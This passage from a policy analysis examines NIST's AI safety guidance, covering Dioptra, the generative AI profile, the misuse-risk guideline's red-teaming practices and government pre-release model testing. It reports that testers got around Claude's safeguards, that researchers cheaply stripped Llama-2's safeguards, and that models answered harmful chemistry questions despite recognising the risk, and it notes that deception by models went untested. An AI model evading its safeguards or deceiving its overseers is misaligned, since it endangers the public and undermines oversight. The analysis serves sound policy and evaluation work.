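NIST offered Dioptra in response to the order's clause on testing environments, but the software was older than the order. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) had already described its design. Open-source development began in 2022, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, and the July 2024 version added a web interface, user accounts and better records of each experiment.

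A user of Dioptra chooses a model, a dataset, an attack and perhaps a defence, and the software measures how much the attack lowers the model's performance. Dioptra covers attacks that distort a model's inputs, corrupt its training data, or extract information about the data or the model's parameters. In NIST's example of corrupted data, a model learns to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. NIST originally built Dioptra for models that classify images, though SC Media reported that users could adapt it to other kinds, such as speech recognition models.

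This is proper measurement work, and the records let someone else repeat a test. But Dioptra measures how badly a model performs under attack, and the main concern in the order about dual-use foundation models was that they might be good at dangerous tasks. A model that resists every attack in Dioptra could still be very good at finding software vulnerabilities for a criminal.

NIST GenAI also began with a task somewhat removed from the harms that the order named. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether software could tell AI-written summaries of news and other articles from human ones. Six teams entered summary-writing systems in the opening round, and 11 entered detectors. One score was the chance that a detector would rate a random AI summary as more likely to be AI-written than a random human summary. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses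 scores 0.5.

Some writing systems fooled most detectors, though some detectors caught nearly all the systems. In the worst pairings, the detector scored 0.5 or less and rated the AI summaries as almost certainly human. Detectors improved over the three rounds of testing. Iyer and colleagues note that text which passes as human can matter for national security when an adversary produces it. However, the pilot did not test whether the systems could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the areas the order had singled out for benchmarks.

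### After the revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed another order telling officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

The revocation did not itself withdraw NIST's guidance. The documents were voluntary, so companies had never been legally required to follow them, and NIST did not need the order to publish them. It had cited its general statute alongside the order in both Federal Register notices, and its authority for the secure software profile comes from a 2014 law about federal information security. The revocation did end the instruction to finish the remaining work. The misuse guideline was still a draft at that point, and no order required the red-teaming guidelines any longer.

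NIST had promised to report to the president on the global standards plan within 180 days of publishing it. The report was due on 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked. NIST reissued the plan that April. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) describes the changes as "minor editorial updates". The 2024 edition opened by citing the order, but the new edition's abstract does not mention it.

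The generative AI profile and Dioptra also outlasted the order. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, says in an update to its *U.S. Department of Commerce Unveils New AI Safety Guidelines and Tools* that both are still relevant to developers under a federal policy that now puts more weight on innovation.

NIST GenAI has grown since the revocation. NIST published the pilot results in June 2025 and ran a trial on AI-written code for testing software. Submissions for the trial's second round closed in March 2026. NIST scheduled new challenges on text and on image watermarks for October 2026. Its website now calls the technology "super intelligence" because Trump ordered federal agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The listed challenges still concern producing and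 detecting AI-generated content.

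## The generative AI profile of July 2024

NIST finished three documents by the July 2024 deadline, and only the generative AI profile (AI 600-1) deals mainly with the harm a model's outputs could do. The profile was NIST's chance to turn the general outcomes of the AI RMF into something a frontier developer could test.

NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), has the same main title as the framework itself. It has three parts. The first describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. The second, which takes up more than half of the document, lists suggested actions in tables. The third is an appendix on governance, content provenance (records of where text, images or data came from), testing before deployment, and incident disclosure.

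Each table starts with a subcategory of the AI RMF and lists actions under it. GV-1.3-002, for example, is the second action under GOVERN 1.3. Tags link each action to one or more of the 12 risks, so a company worried about privacy can find the relevant actions. The profile lists 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage.

The profile covers 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. The 23 it omits include MAP 1.5, on documenting risk tolerance, and MANAGE 1.1, on deciding whether to proceed. Alder and Birch, the two hypothetical developers, differed on these two points. NIST touches on both subjects under GOVERN 1.3, but there too it lets the company set its own risk tolerance.

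### The twelve risks

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks and misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the computing that models need |
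| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation |
| Information security | Hacking with the help of AI, and attacks on AI systems |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets |
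| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or badly vetted data and software from suppliers |

Most of these risks matter to a bank or a hospital as much as to a frontier developer. Only the CBRN entry and half of the information security entry match dangers that Executive Order 14110 used to define a dual-use foundation model. The profile has no entry for the third danger named in the order, a model that evades human control through deception.

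Holistic AI's *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles* (2024), a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, reproduces the April draft's definition of "Human AI Configuration", which included misaligned goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". NIST dropped both from the final definition, and none of the 212 actions involves testing whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. A footnote in the final text quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops just before the part about dangerous capabilities.

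### From the April draft to the final text

NIST drew on a Generative AI Public Working Group, which had more than 2,500 members according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden’s Executive Order*. The group was open to the public and met in a virtual workspace. NIST then combined the group's work with the answers to the December 2023 request for information.

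The group limited itself to the four topics that later made up the appendix, and NIST says the suggested actions mainly address those. This probably explains why more actions in the tables are tagged for information integrity (about 70, many of them about watermarks and other ways of tracing content) than for CBRN (31).

The draft listed more than 400 actions, about twice as many as the final version. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced 13 risks, although the draft listed 12. NIST's list of commenters on the draft includes Amazon, the American Bankers Association, three music industry groups and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. It would have been hard to write one list of actions that suited all of them.

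The final profile's shorter list is easier to use, but NIST dropped the draft's "foundational" label, leaving every action equally optional. Tech Policy Press reported that the label marked the minimum set of actions for managing the risks of generative AI. A regulator or legislature could have used that minimum as the basis for compulsory requirements.

NIST also softened some of the wording. One of the draft's actions under GOVERN 1.1, a foundational subcategory, was "Disclose use of GAI [generative AI] to end users". In the final text, NIST moved the idea to MAP 5.1 and changed it to "Consider disclosing". An inspector can find out whether a company told its users that they were dealing with AI, which is much more useful to know than whether it considered telling them.

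NIST strengthened the text on weapons. In *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons, objected that the draft treated the danger as one of "CBRN Information". The centre thought this too broad, because it covered general facts about anthrax, which also occurs in nature, and too narrow, because an automated laboratory that could make a virus from scratch would be dangerous without giving anyone information. All four draft actions the centre quoted were about keeping weapons information out of training data or checking for it there. The centre also wanted actions for training, deployment and the period after deployment.

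NIST renamed the risk "CBRN Information or Capabilities". The actions in the final profile range from planning before development to monitoring after release. NIST did not adopt the centre's suggestion to separate the four kinds of weapon, which would have let it give different advice on each.

### What NIST wrote about weapons in 2024

The CBRN entry is less than a page long. NIST notes that much of the relevant biology and chemistry is already public, and that large language models could help someone without scientific training to analyse it and put it together. But the recent research NIST cites found that models gave "minimal assistance" beyond a search engine in planning a biological attack, and NIST concluded that those models did not substantially raise the likelihood of one. Anyone making a weapon would still need expertise, materials and equipment. A chatbot might therefore help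 attackers a good deal if what stops them now is a lack of information, but it might not if they lack laboratory skill.

NIST treated biological and chemical design tools separately. These specialised systems are trained on scientific data and help researchers design molecules or organisms. NIST thought they might add abilities that text-based models lacked. It recommended monitoring how much AI tools can help someone plan an attack, and which other tools and data the AI tools can access.

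The evidence was thinner than the entry implies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that in an OpenAI study, experts with access to GPT-4 had scored higher for accuracy on all five measures of planning a biological weapon. The differences were not statistically significant, so chance could have produced them, but a study this small can also miss a real effect. The centre added that no published study had measured the help from a model deliberately trained on virology papers, or from a language model working with a design tool.

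NIST's assessment applied to the models available at the time. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic put stricter protections on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next, still stricter level of protection.

Some of the 31 actions tagged CBRN concern organisation, such as bringing in national security professionals and protecting whistleblowers. Others call for companies to take "reasonable measures" to find weapons information in their training data and remove it "where appropriate". One recommends a testing environment such as Dioptra, which does not test whether a model can help with a weapon.

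Two of the profile's actions improve on the AI RMF. Under the framework, Birch could avoid the advice to stop by arguing that an improbable attack is not a "present" risk. That argument fails under the profile, because GV-1.3-006 has companies reconsider their risk tolerances to account for cases where "large-scale risks could occur". GV-1.3-007 has them devise a plan to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk, though Birch would still decide when to use its plan.

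### Three actions on testing

Here are three of the CBRN actions on testing, with the answers they give to the five questions for a standard that could bind:

| Question | GV-1.2-002, on capabilities | GV-1.3-002, on thresholds | MS-2.6-007, on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Any organisation that finds it relevant | Any organisation that finds it relevant | Any organisation that finds it relevant |
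| What must they do? | "Establish policies to evaluate" risky capabilities and safeguards, before release and afterwards | "Establish minimum thresholds" and review them when approving a release | "Regularly evaluate" how people might get round safety measures |
| What result is enough? | None given | Whatever threshold the organisation chose | None given |
| How does the check work? | By evaluations of an unstated kind | By measuring capabilities and risks in an unstated way | Not stated |
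| Who checks? | Internal and external evaluators | Nobody named | Nobody named |

GV-1.2-002 is the best of the three. It includes both a company's own staff and outsiders, whereas MEASURE 1.3 in the framework let the company choose between them. Its weakness is that a company only has to establish a policy, so it could comply before anyone had evaluated anything.

Alder's limit of 5 percentage points of uplift and Birch's limit of 30 both count as minimum thresholds under GV-1.3-002, and both companies reviewed their limits before deciding on release. The profile, like the framework, therefore does not distinguish between the two companies. Spending one afternoon every January trying to trick the model would count as regular testing under MS-2.6-007.

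NIST was more specific where it had existing tests to cite. For bias, the profile names three sets of test questions that a company might use, but it names none for weapons. No suggested action in the profile contains a numerical limit.

Suppose a legislature wanted to make GV-1.2-002 enforceable. It would need to add something like this, with all the figures here only for illustration:

- **Who:** every developer that offers the public a model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power.
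- **What:** before release and every six months afterwards, the developer has novices attempt a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks. One group uses the model with its safeguards removed, and a control group has only the internet.
- **Result:** the developer may release the model only if the test shows with 95 percent confidence that the uplift is below 10 points.
- **Method:** a published protocol fixes the tasks, the time allowed, the number of volunteers and the statistics, and the developer keeps the records.
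- **Checker:** an accredited laboratory with no financial stake in the release runs the test and reports to a regulator.

A test needs enough volunteers to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the example of Alder and Birch, 10 percent of people succeeded without the model and 25 percent with it. If each group had 50 people, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 0 to 30 points, so the model might be no help at all or might be at Birch's limit. With 500 people in each group, the interval would shrink to between about 10 and 20 points, enough to show that the model was above Alder's limit and below Birch's. A rule that set a threshold but no sample size would let a developer run a small test and argue about what the result meant.

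GV-1.2-002 provides the idea of outside testing but very little of the rule. NIST could have written the protocol, given time and money for the research, but only Congress or a regulator could have set the 10-point limit and decided which companies to cover.

### Risks without evidence

NIST limited the profile to risks that had "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time. It did not consider "speculative risks" that more advanced future systems might pose, though it left room to add risks in later updates. It described the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, which made even known risks hard to estimate.

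There is a good case for the limit. People trust NIST because it measures things, and advice about an ability nobody had observed would have been guesswork published under its name. The list of things a future model might do is also open-ended, and the profile's 212 actions are already a lot for a company to read. Other harms were well documented. NIST cites a report that found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in commonly used training datasets, a finding that a developer could act on at once.

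The objection is that evidence about a frontier model arrives after someone has built it, and sometimes too late to withdraw the model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was most worried about developers who publish a model's weights, since they cannot take them back. It described MIT researchers who spent only $200 on computing to remove the safeguards that stopped the open model Llama-2-70B from helping a user who said they planned to release a biological weapon. The developers of Evo, a biological design tool, had left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, out of its training data. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect people. The centre wanted developers to assess future capabilities as well as current ones, so that they could add protections before release.

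NIST did not keep strictly to its own limit. The CBRN entry opens with "In the future", and the studies it cites had found little effect. In 2024 there was only a plausible route to harm and some early attempts to measure it. NIST also suggests, in GV-1.3-003, that companies write a test plan for weapons and hacking "before developing highly capable models", which applies to models that do not exist yet.

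That action suggests that NIST would have done better to draw the line between testing models and restricting them. A developer needs good evidence of danger before it gives up a valuable model, but much less to justify running a test. NIST could have kept its evidence rule for advice on restricting models and still told developers to test for abilities that nobody had yet seen. Deception was an obvious candidate, since the order had named it and the draft had mentioned it. There was no agreed test for deception in mid-2024, so an action on deception would have been as loose as those on weapons. A company could have met it with a weak test, but would still have had to look for deception before release.

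## Red-teaming guidance and tests of frontier models

NIST wrote its generative AI profile for every company that uses generative AI. On the day it published the final version, its AI Safety Institute released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a guideline for a much smaller group, the developers of those models. The guideline was also NIST's main response to the red-teaming clause in Executive Order 14110. Of everything NIST wrote in 2023 and 2024, it comes closest to a safety standard for frontier models.

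Misuse here means deliberate harm, so accidents are outside the guideline's scope. NIST's examples of misuse include weapons, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), but noted the need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

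### From threat profiles to disclosure

The July draft has seven objectives and 21 practices. For nearly every practice, NIST lists documents that would help an outsider see whether the developer had followed it. A developer may use a different method, but NIST then expects similar documents and an explanation of why that method works at least as well.

Before the model exists, the developer writes "threat profiles", each of which describes who might misuse the model, which of its abilities they would use and what they could do with them. The developer estimates the harm, taking into account what the attacker could already do with other tools. It also forecasts the new model's abilities from those of similar models, and NIST suggests testing during development if the forecast is uncertain. This approach was an advance on the generative AI profile, which was mostly limited to risks with existing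 evidence.

Next, the developer decides how much risk to accept. NIST recommends setting a threshold for each threat profile but leaves the level to the developer, who weighs the model's benefits against the risk. The developer may also revise the threshold if the expected benefits grow. For example, Birch, the hypothetical company that tolerates an uplift of 30 percentage points, could raise its limit to 40 if it came to expect more benefit from its model.

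The third objective deals with theft, since anyone who steals a model's weights can ignore the limits the company places on its customers. Before building a more capable model, the developer should combine its forecast of the model's abilities with the chance of theft. If the result exceeds the developer's threshold, NIST advises it to "adjust or halt further development". This advice is among the firmest in the guideline because it could stop a company from building a model as well as from releasing one.

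NIST then describes two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what the model can do. A developer can begin with cheap automated tests on harmless tasks, then move to slower, more precise ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Red-teaming checks whether an attacker could get past the safeguards. Before claiming that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, a company should check that an adequately resourced red team has failed.

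The executive order had left open how thorough a red team should be. NIST advises companies to compare the team with the attacker. If the team has two weeks and a criminal group might have a year, the company can make the team's task easier, for example by splitting it into parts or giving the team more access to the model. The company should account for any remaining gap when it interprets the result. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and should consist of outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" of the developer. NIST does not set a minimum number of hours or people, so two companies could still run very different tests.

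NIST advises developers to release a model only if the risk is within their own tolerance, and otherwise to decide whether the release should be "modified, delayed, or canceled". It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release.

After release, the developer should watch for misuse, plan how to respond to it, protect employees who report problems, and promise not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith. It should also publish regular reports on its tests and safeguards.

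The July draft recommends that a company share its documents, including its thresholds, with people who are independent of the project and free to expose failings in public. Birch could still choose a 30-point limit under the draft, but somebody outside the company would know about it, whereas Birch could keep the limit to itself under the AI RMF.

### The second draft

The AI Safety Institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the order was revoked. It had received comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The new draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has 20 practices. It adds appendices on measuring risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also adds a section for other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers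 and websites that host models.

NIST's advice on testing improved. It now tells developers to get the best performance they can out of a model during a test, by adjusting the prompts, giving it extra software or training it further. Otherwise, a dangerous model can look harmless. NIST also says that when testers use a harmless task in place of a dangerous one, the harmless task should be at least as easy. If a red team fails at a harder task, that doesn't show that a real attack would fail.

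Several changes made the guideline less demanding:

- The practice of setting an unacceptable level of risk disappeared. Developers instead match each dangerous ability to suitable protections, and consider the risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances".
- Independence became one of several factors in choosing a red team, along with expertise and diversity of perspectives.
- The main text on release dropped "canceled" and kept "modified or delayed", although an appendix still lists stopping development as an option.
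- Developers now share their detailed documents with other companies in the supply chain "as appropriate". NIST removed the advice that the recipients should be independent and able to expose failings.

The second draft is a better testing manual than the first, but it puts less pressure on a company that gets a bad result. Birch would no longer need to write down a threshold for each threat or show its thresholds to anyone independent.

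### Comments and open-weight models

Some of the changes resemble what commenters had asked for. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, asked NIST to call a practice "aspirational" where it could not offer technical guidance on carrying it out. SIIA also objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. NIST did not adopt the label, but it conceded in a footnote to the second draft that the science may not yet allow developers to meet every objective in full. It also wrote in the main text that practice may vary with a developer's size and resources.

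The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, asked NIST to reorder the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to the aftermath of an incident. NIST kept the seven objectives but added a diagram that places them along that life cycle. The Center for AI Policy praised the extra detail on timing and the advice for the supply chain in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025).

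NIST acted less on other requests. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that misuse could spread through networks of AI systems that work together. The second draft does not list this among its main challenges. NIST also left out accidents again, so MIRI's concern remained.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, posed a harder problem. Much of the July draft assumed that developers would keep control of their models and could monitor use or cut off access, which they cannot do once they publish the weights. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that supports open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft.

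NIST now suggests that a developer planning to release a model's weights first offer the model through an API, which lets customers use it while it runs on the developer's computers. After the release, the developer can collect reports of misuse and work with the websites that host copies of the model.

The second draft also puts more weight on "marginal risk", the extra danger a model adds to what is already available. This helps open-weight developers whose models add little to the tools people can already download. There is a good case for this emphasis, because withholding such models would protect hardly anyone and would deprive people of the benefits.

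But the baseline rises as capable models become publicly available. In the Alder and Birch example, the model raised the amateurs' success rate from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose a competitor then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, making 25 percent the new baseline. If the next model raises the rate to 28 percent, its marginal uplift is only 3 points, within even Alder's strict limit of 5, but the rate is 18 points higher than it was before any of these models. A series of small increases could add up to a large danger without any developer exceeding its limit. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as volunteers who have only a search engine, would at least measure the total increase.

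### The missing final version

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. NIST finalised the guideline in mid-2025, according to an August 2025 update to *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* (Werner, 2024), an article on the website of the auditing company BABL AI.

The report of a final version is almost certainly wrong. In March 2026, NIST still listed the second draft among its current drafts. That is weak evidence on its own, because the list also includes the July 2024 draft that the second one replaced. But NIST's news list, which runs to an evaluation from April 2026, includes the second draft and no final version (NIST does list later documents in the same series). ExecutiveGov, a news site about the federal government, also described NIST's plans for new AI security guidance as drawing on "Draft NIST AI 800-1". Even BABL AI's website is inconsistent,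 since *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still called the guideline a draft in an update of March 2026.

NIST may be replacing AI 800-1, its misuse guideline. In November 2026, it released a draft on evaluating uplift, numbered SP 2400-801. Earlier that month, NIST (2026) had issued a new draft of its guide to attacks on AI systems, changing the guide's number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. The matching number is weak evidence, though, and measuring uplift is only one part of what the misuse guideline covered. Comments on the uplift draft close on 22 February 2027.

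### A threshold and an assessor

Here are the two drafts' answers to the five questions for a standard that could bind:

| Question | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Mainly the original developers of dual-use foundation models | The same, with some advice for other companies in the supply chain |
| What must they do? | Follow 21 suggested practices, or alternatives that work as well | Follow 20 suggested practices, or alternatives that work as well |
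| What result is enough? | A risk below the thresholds the developer has set | A risk the developer judges to be adequately managed and within its own tolerance |
| How does the check work? | By capability tests and red-teaming, described in enough detail for others to repeat the capability tests | The same, with more guidance on testing |
| Who checks? | Independent red teams, and independent people who see the documents | Red teams chosen partly for their independence |

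The guideline improves on the AI RMF and the generative AI profile on the first, second and fourth questions. It addresses the companies that matter most, its practices are specific, and its record-keeping standard would let another laboratory repeat a capability test. A legislature would still need to define the covered models more clearly than the order does.

Neither draft's main text sets a numerical limit on risk. The July draft partly identifies an assessor by recommending that outsiders attack the safeguards and read the documents. But the developer picks the red team and interprets its findings, and no outsider can rule that the model has failed. Under either draft, Alder would still hold its model back and Birch would still release its own.

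A law could still have used parts of the July draft with little rewriting. An inspector could check whether a company had written threat profiles, hired an outside red team and published a report with each major version, without deciding how much danger is acceptable. The public would have learned far more about Birch under such a law, but the law would not have stopped the release.

### Testing by agreement

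While it was collecting comments on the first draft, the AI Safety Institute also began to test models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major new models before and after release. It and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute then jointly tested two models before their release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institutes published their findings that November and December.

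The institutes gave each model sets of tasks in biology, hacking and software development, and compared its scores with those of earlier models. o1 solved 45 percent of a collection of public hacking challenges, while the best of the earlier models solved 35 percent. Claude solved 32.5 percent, slightly fewer than the best model in its comparison. The institutes also tested Claude's safeguards, and the American testers got around them in most cases using publicly known methods.

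The last result was useful to Anthropic and to anyone relying on those safeguards, but the arrangement had limits. The companies decided whether each model was safe to release. The institutes had no pass mark and gave no verdict on that question in either report.

The companies also decided whether the tests would happen at all, and a developer that feared the results could have refused to sign an agreement. Agreements do offer more than buying access as a customer, because a willing developer can let testers in before release and explain how its system works. But this cooperation lasts only as long as the company sees some benefit in it.

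Consent matters much less for open-weight models, because anyone can download them. In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It did not need DeepSeek's permission. NIST can therefore study some Chinese models more freely than American companies' closed models.

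In May 2026, the Department of Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to submit models to CAISI for a review of their national security implications. The government soon took down the press release. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) cites a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with the decision attributed the removal to sensitivities within the White House.

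### Newer guidance and benchmarks

NIST has also worked on interpreting test results. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse a language model's scores. For example, if a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 70 percent. But if the questions are a random sample of all the questions someone might ask, the 95 percent confidence interval for its score on the whole range runs from about 61 to 79 percent. Anyone writing a rule with a limit of 75 percent would have to specify which of these figures counts. AI 800-4 gathers findings from workshops and published research on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

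Another difficulty is that models may have seen the test questions during training. Both drafts of the misuse guideline advise developers to avoid this overlap and measure any that remains. NIST can reduce the problem by keeping its own questions private. In July 2026 it introduced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

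Scale AI took the same approach to DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it released in October 2026 after working with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from a research agreement the two announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts put together 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them.

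Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67 percent. If the questions are a fair sample of the field, a test of this size has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the best models' lead is probably real.

The results on safeguards are more worrying. The models' assessments of a question's potential for harm often differed from those of experts. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use, it usually answered the question anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

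DualChem gives NIST a substantial private test that it lacked in 2024, covering one of the areas the executive order had singled out. The test does not measure how much a model would help an amateur, because answering a question correctly is different from helping someone carry out a laboratory procedure.

The benchmark also does not set a pass mark. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that it was the government's job to analyse the results and make policy decisions. The government might not do this in public, because ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

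## How earlier NIST documents became binding

Other bodies can make a NIST document binding on the people and organizations they have legal power over. Presidents, regulators, legislatures and government buyers have all done this with NIST's computer security documents, some of which began as voluntary guidance much like the AI RMF.

### An order to federal agencies

In February 2014, NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary document for companies that run critical infrastructure. It lists outcomes, as the AI RMF later did, and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

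Three years later, President Trump's *Executive Order 13800* (2017) made the framework compulsory for the federal government by directing every agency head to use it "or any successor document" to manage cyber risk. CRS, the research service of Congress, noted that the previous administration had not explicitly told agencies to use the framework.

The framework still set no limit on acceptable risk, so the order required officials to judge whether each agency's choices were acceptable. Each agency head had 90 days to report which risks the agency had reduced, which it had accepted and why. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the director of the Office of Management and Budget then had to decide whether those choices were "appropriate and sufficient" for the government as a whole. Under a similar order, Birch, the hypothetical AI developer with a 30-point limit on uplift, would have had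 to defend that limit to officials who could reject it.

Trump could do this because agencies answer to the president. Private companies do not, but a president can set conditions for those that sell to the government. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14144* (2025) called for contract terms requiring software suppliers to attest to secure development practices. It also directed the budget office to add practices from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework to its requirements for suppliers. Biden signed the order four days before leaving office, and Trump removed the plan for contract terms that June.

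### Validated encryption

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) bind agencies and put pressure on the companies that sell to them. An agency that encrypts sensitive information must use a product that has passed independent testing against FIPS 140-3 or its predecessor. Vendors can ignore the standard, but they lose federal customers if they do.

NIST and the Canadian government have run the validation programme since 1995. Testing suits encryption because much of the work has one right answer, which a test of biological uplift does not have. With AES, the most common encryption method, a given key and block of data always produce the same output, so a laboratory can feed in data whose correct output it already knows, and a single wrong bit means failure.

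### A regulator's rule

A 2010 Drug Enforcement Administration rule allowed doctors to prescribe controlled drugs, such as opioids, electronically. A doctor who signs prescriptions with a hardware token must use one that meets at least the lowest security level of FIPS 140-2, a NIST standard. The rule also relies on a NIST guideline about electronic authentication, otherwise only advice, for checking doctors' identities.

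A doctor who has never heard of NIST can therefore break the law by using the wrong authentication token. NIST supplied the technical content, but the drug agency decided whom to cover and which security level was enough, and it already had the power to punish offenders.

### A defence in court

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 offers companies a defence when hackers steal personal data and the victims sue for careless security. To qualify, a company must have a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to a framework listed in the law. The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for government contractors.

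The law does not punish companies that have no programme, and it sets no minimum level of security. A company that never expects to be sued gains nothing from the law. It is also hard to judge whether a programme conformed closely enough, and the wording leaves that decision to a court after the harm has occurred.

### A contract clause: SP 800-171

SP 800-171 is the best case to study in detail because it began as a NIST publication and became a binding requirement, with compliance scored numerically. It sets requirements for protecting "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but the government still wants kept safe, such as technical drawings of an aircraft part. Suppliers hold a great deal of this information on their own computers, where the standards for federal systems do not apply.

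NIST published the first version in June 2015. Unlike the AI RMF, it was meant for legal use from the start. NIST says the requirements are intended for agencies to put into contracts and other agreements.

The Department of Defense put SP 800-171 into a standard contract clause that August. After contractors objected that they needed more time, it gave them until 31 December 2017 to comply. The Federal Register (2016) printed the final version of the clause on 21 October 2016. Under that version, a contractor could ask to skip a requirement that did not apply or to use an equally effective alternative, and the department's chief information officer decided whether to allow it. In the misuse guideline for AI, by contrast, the developer judges its own alternatives.

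The requirement's weakness was that usually nobody checked whether companies met it. By submitting a bid, a company represented that it would implement SP 800-171, and a company with gaps could point to a written plan for closing them. In July 2019, a year and a half after the deadline, the department's inspector general reported that contractors were not consistently using basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity to log in.

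### The parts that made it checkable

*Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information in Nonfederal Systems and Organizations* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2020) sets out Revision 2, the version the department now enforces. Contractors cannot choose which of its 110 requirements to meet. One requirement is to limit unsuccessful login attempts.

A companion document, SP 800-171A, explains how to check each requirement. For login attempts, the assessor checks whether the company has defined a way of limiting them, and then whether that method is in place. The assessor can examine records, interview staff and test the system. NIST published the document in June 2018, six months after the deadline for contractors to comply with the requirements. A newer edition, NIST's *Assessing CUI Security Requirements* (2024), accompanies a later revision of the requirements.

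The Department of Defense added a scoring method (DoD 2020). A company starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it has not met, depending on how much the gap matters. The possible deductions add up to 313, so a company that has met none of the requirements scores −203, according to *DoD Assessment Methodology*, a guide from the compliance software company Secureframe.

Take a hypothetical supplier, Cedar, which meets 104 of the 110 requirements and has these gaps:

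| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| No multifactor authentication | 5 |
| No scans for known software weaknesses | 5 |
| No regular assessment of its risks | 3 |
| Encryption that works but has no federal validation | 3 |
| No test of its plan for handling a cyberattack | 1 |
| Idle screens do not lock | 1 |
| **Total** | **18** |

Cedar scores 110 − 18 = 92. The department later added a pass mark. A company passes outright with 110, and it can pass conditionally with 88 or more if its remaining gaps are minor. Cedar's 92 is high enough for a conditional pass, but its first three gaps are too serious, so it fails. If it closes those three, its score rises to 105 and it passes conditionally. It then has 180 days to fix the rest, the limit for all conditional passes under the federal regulations (eCFR).

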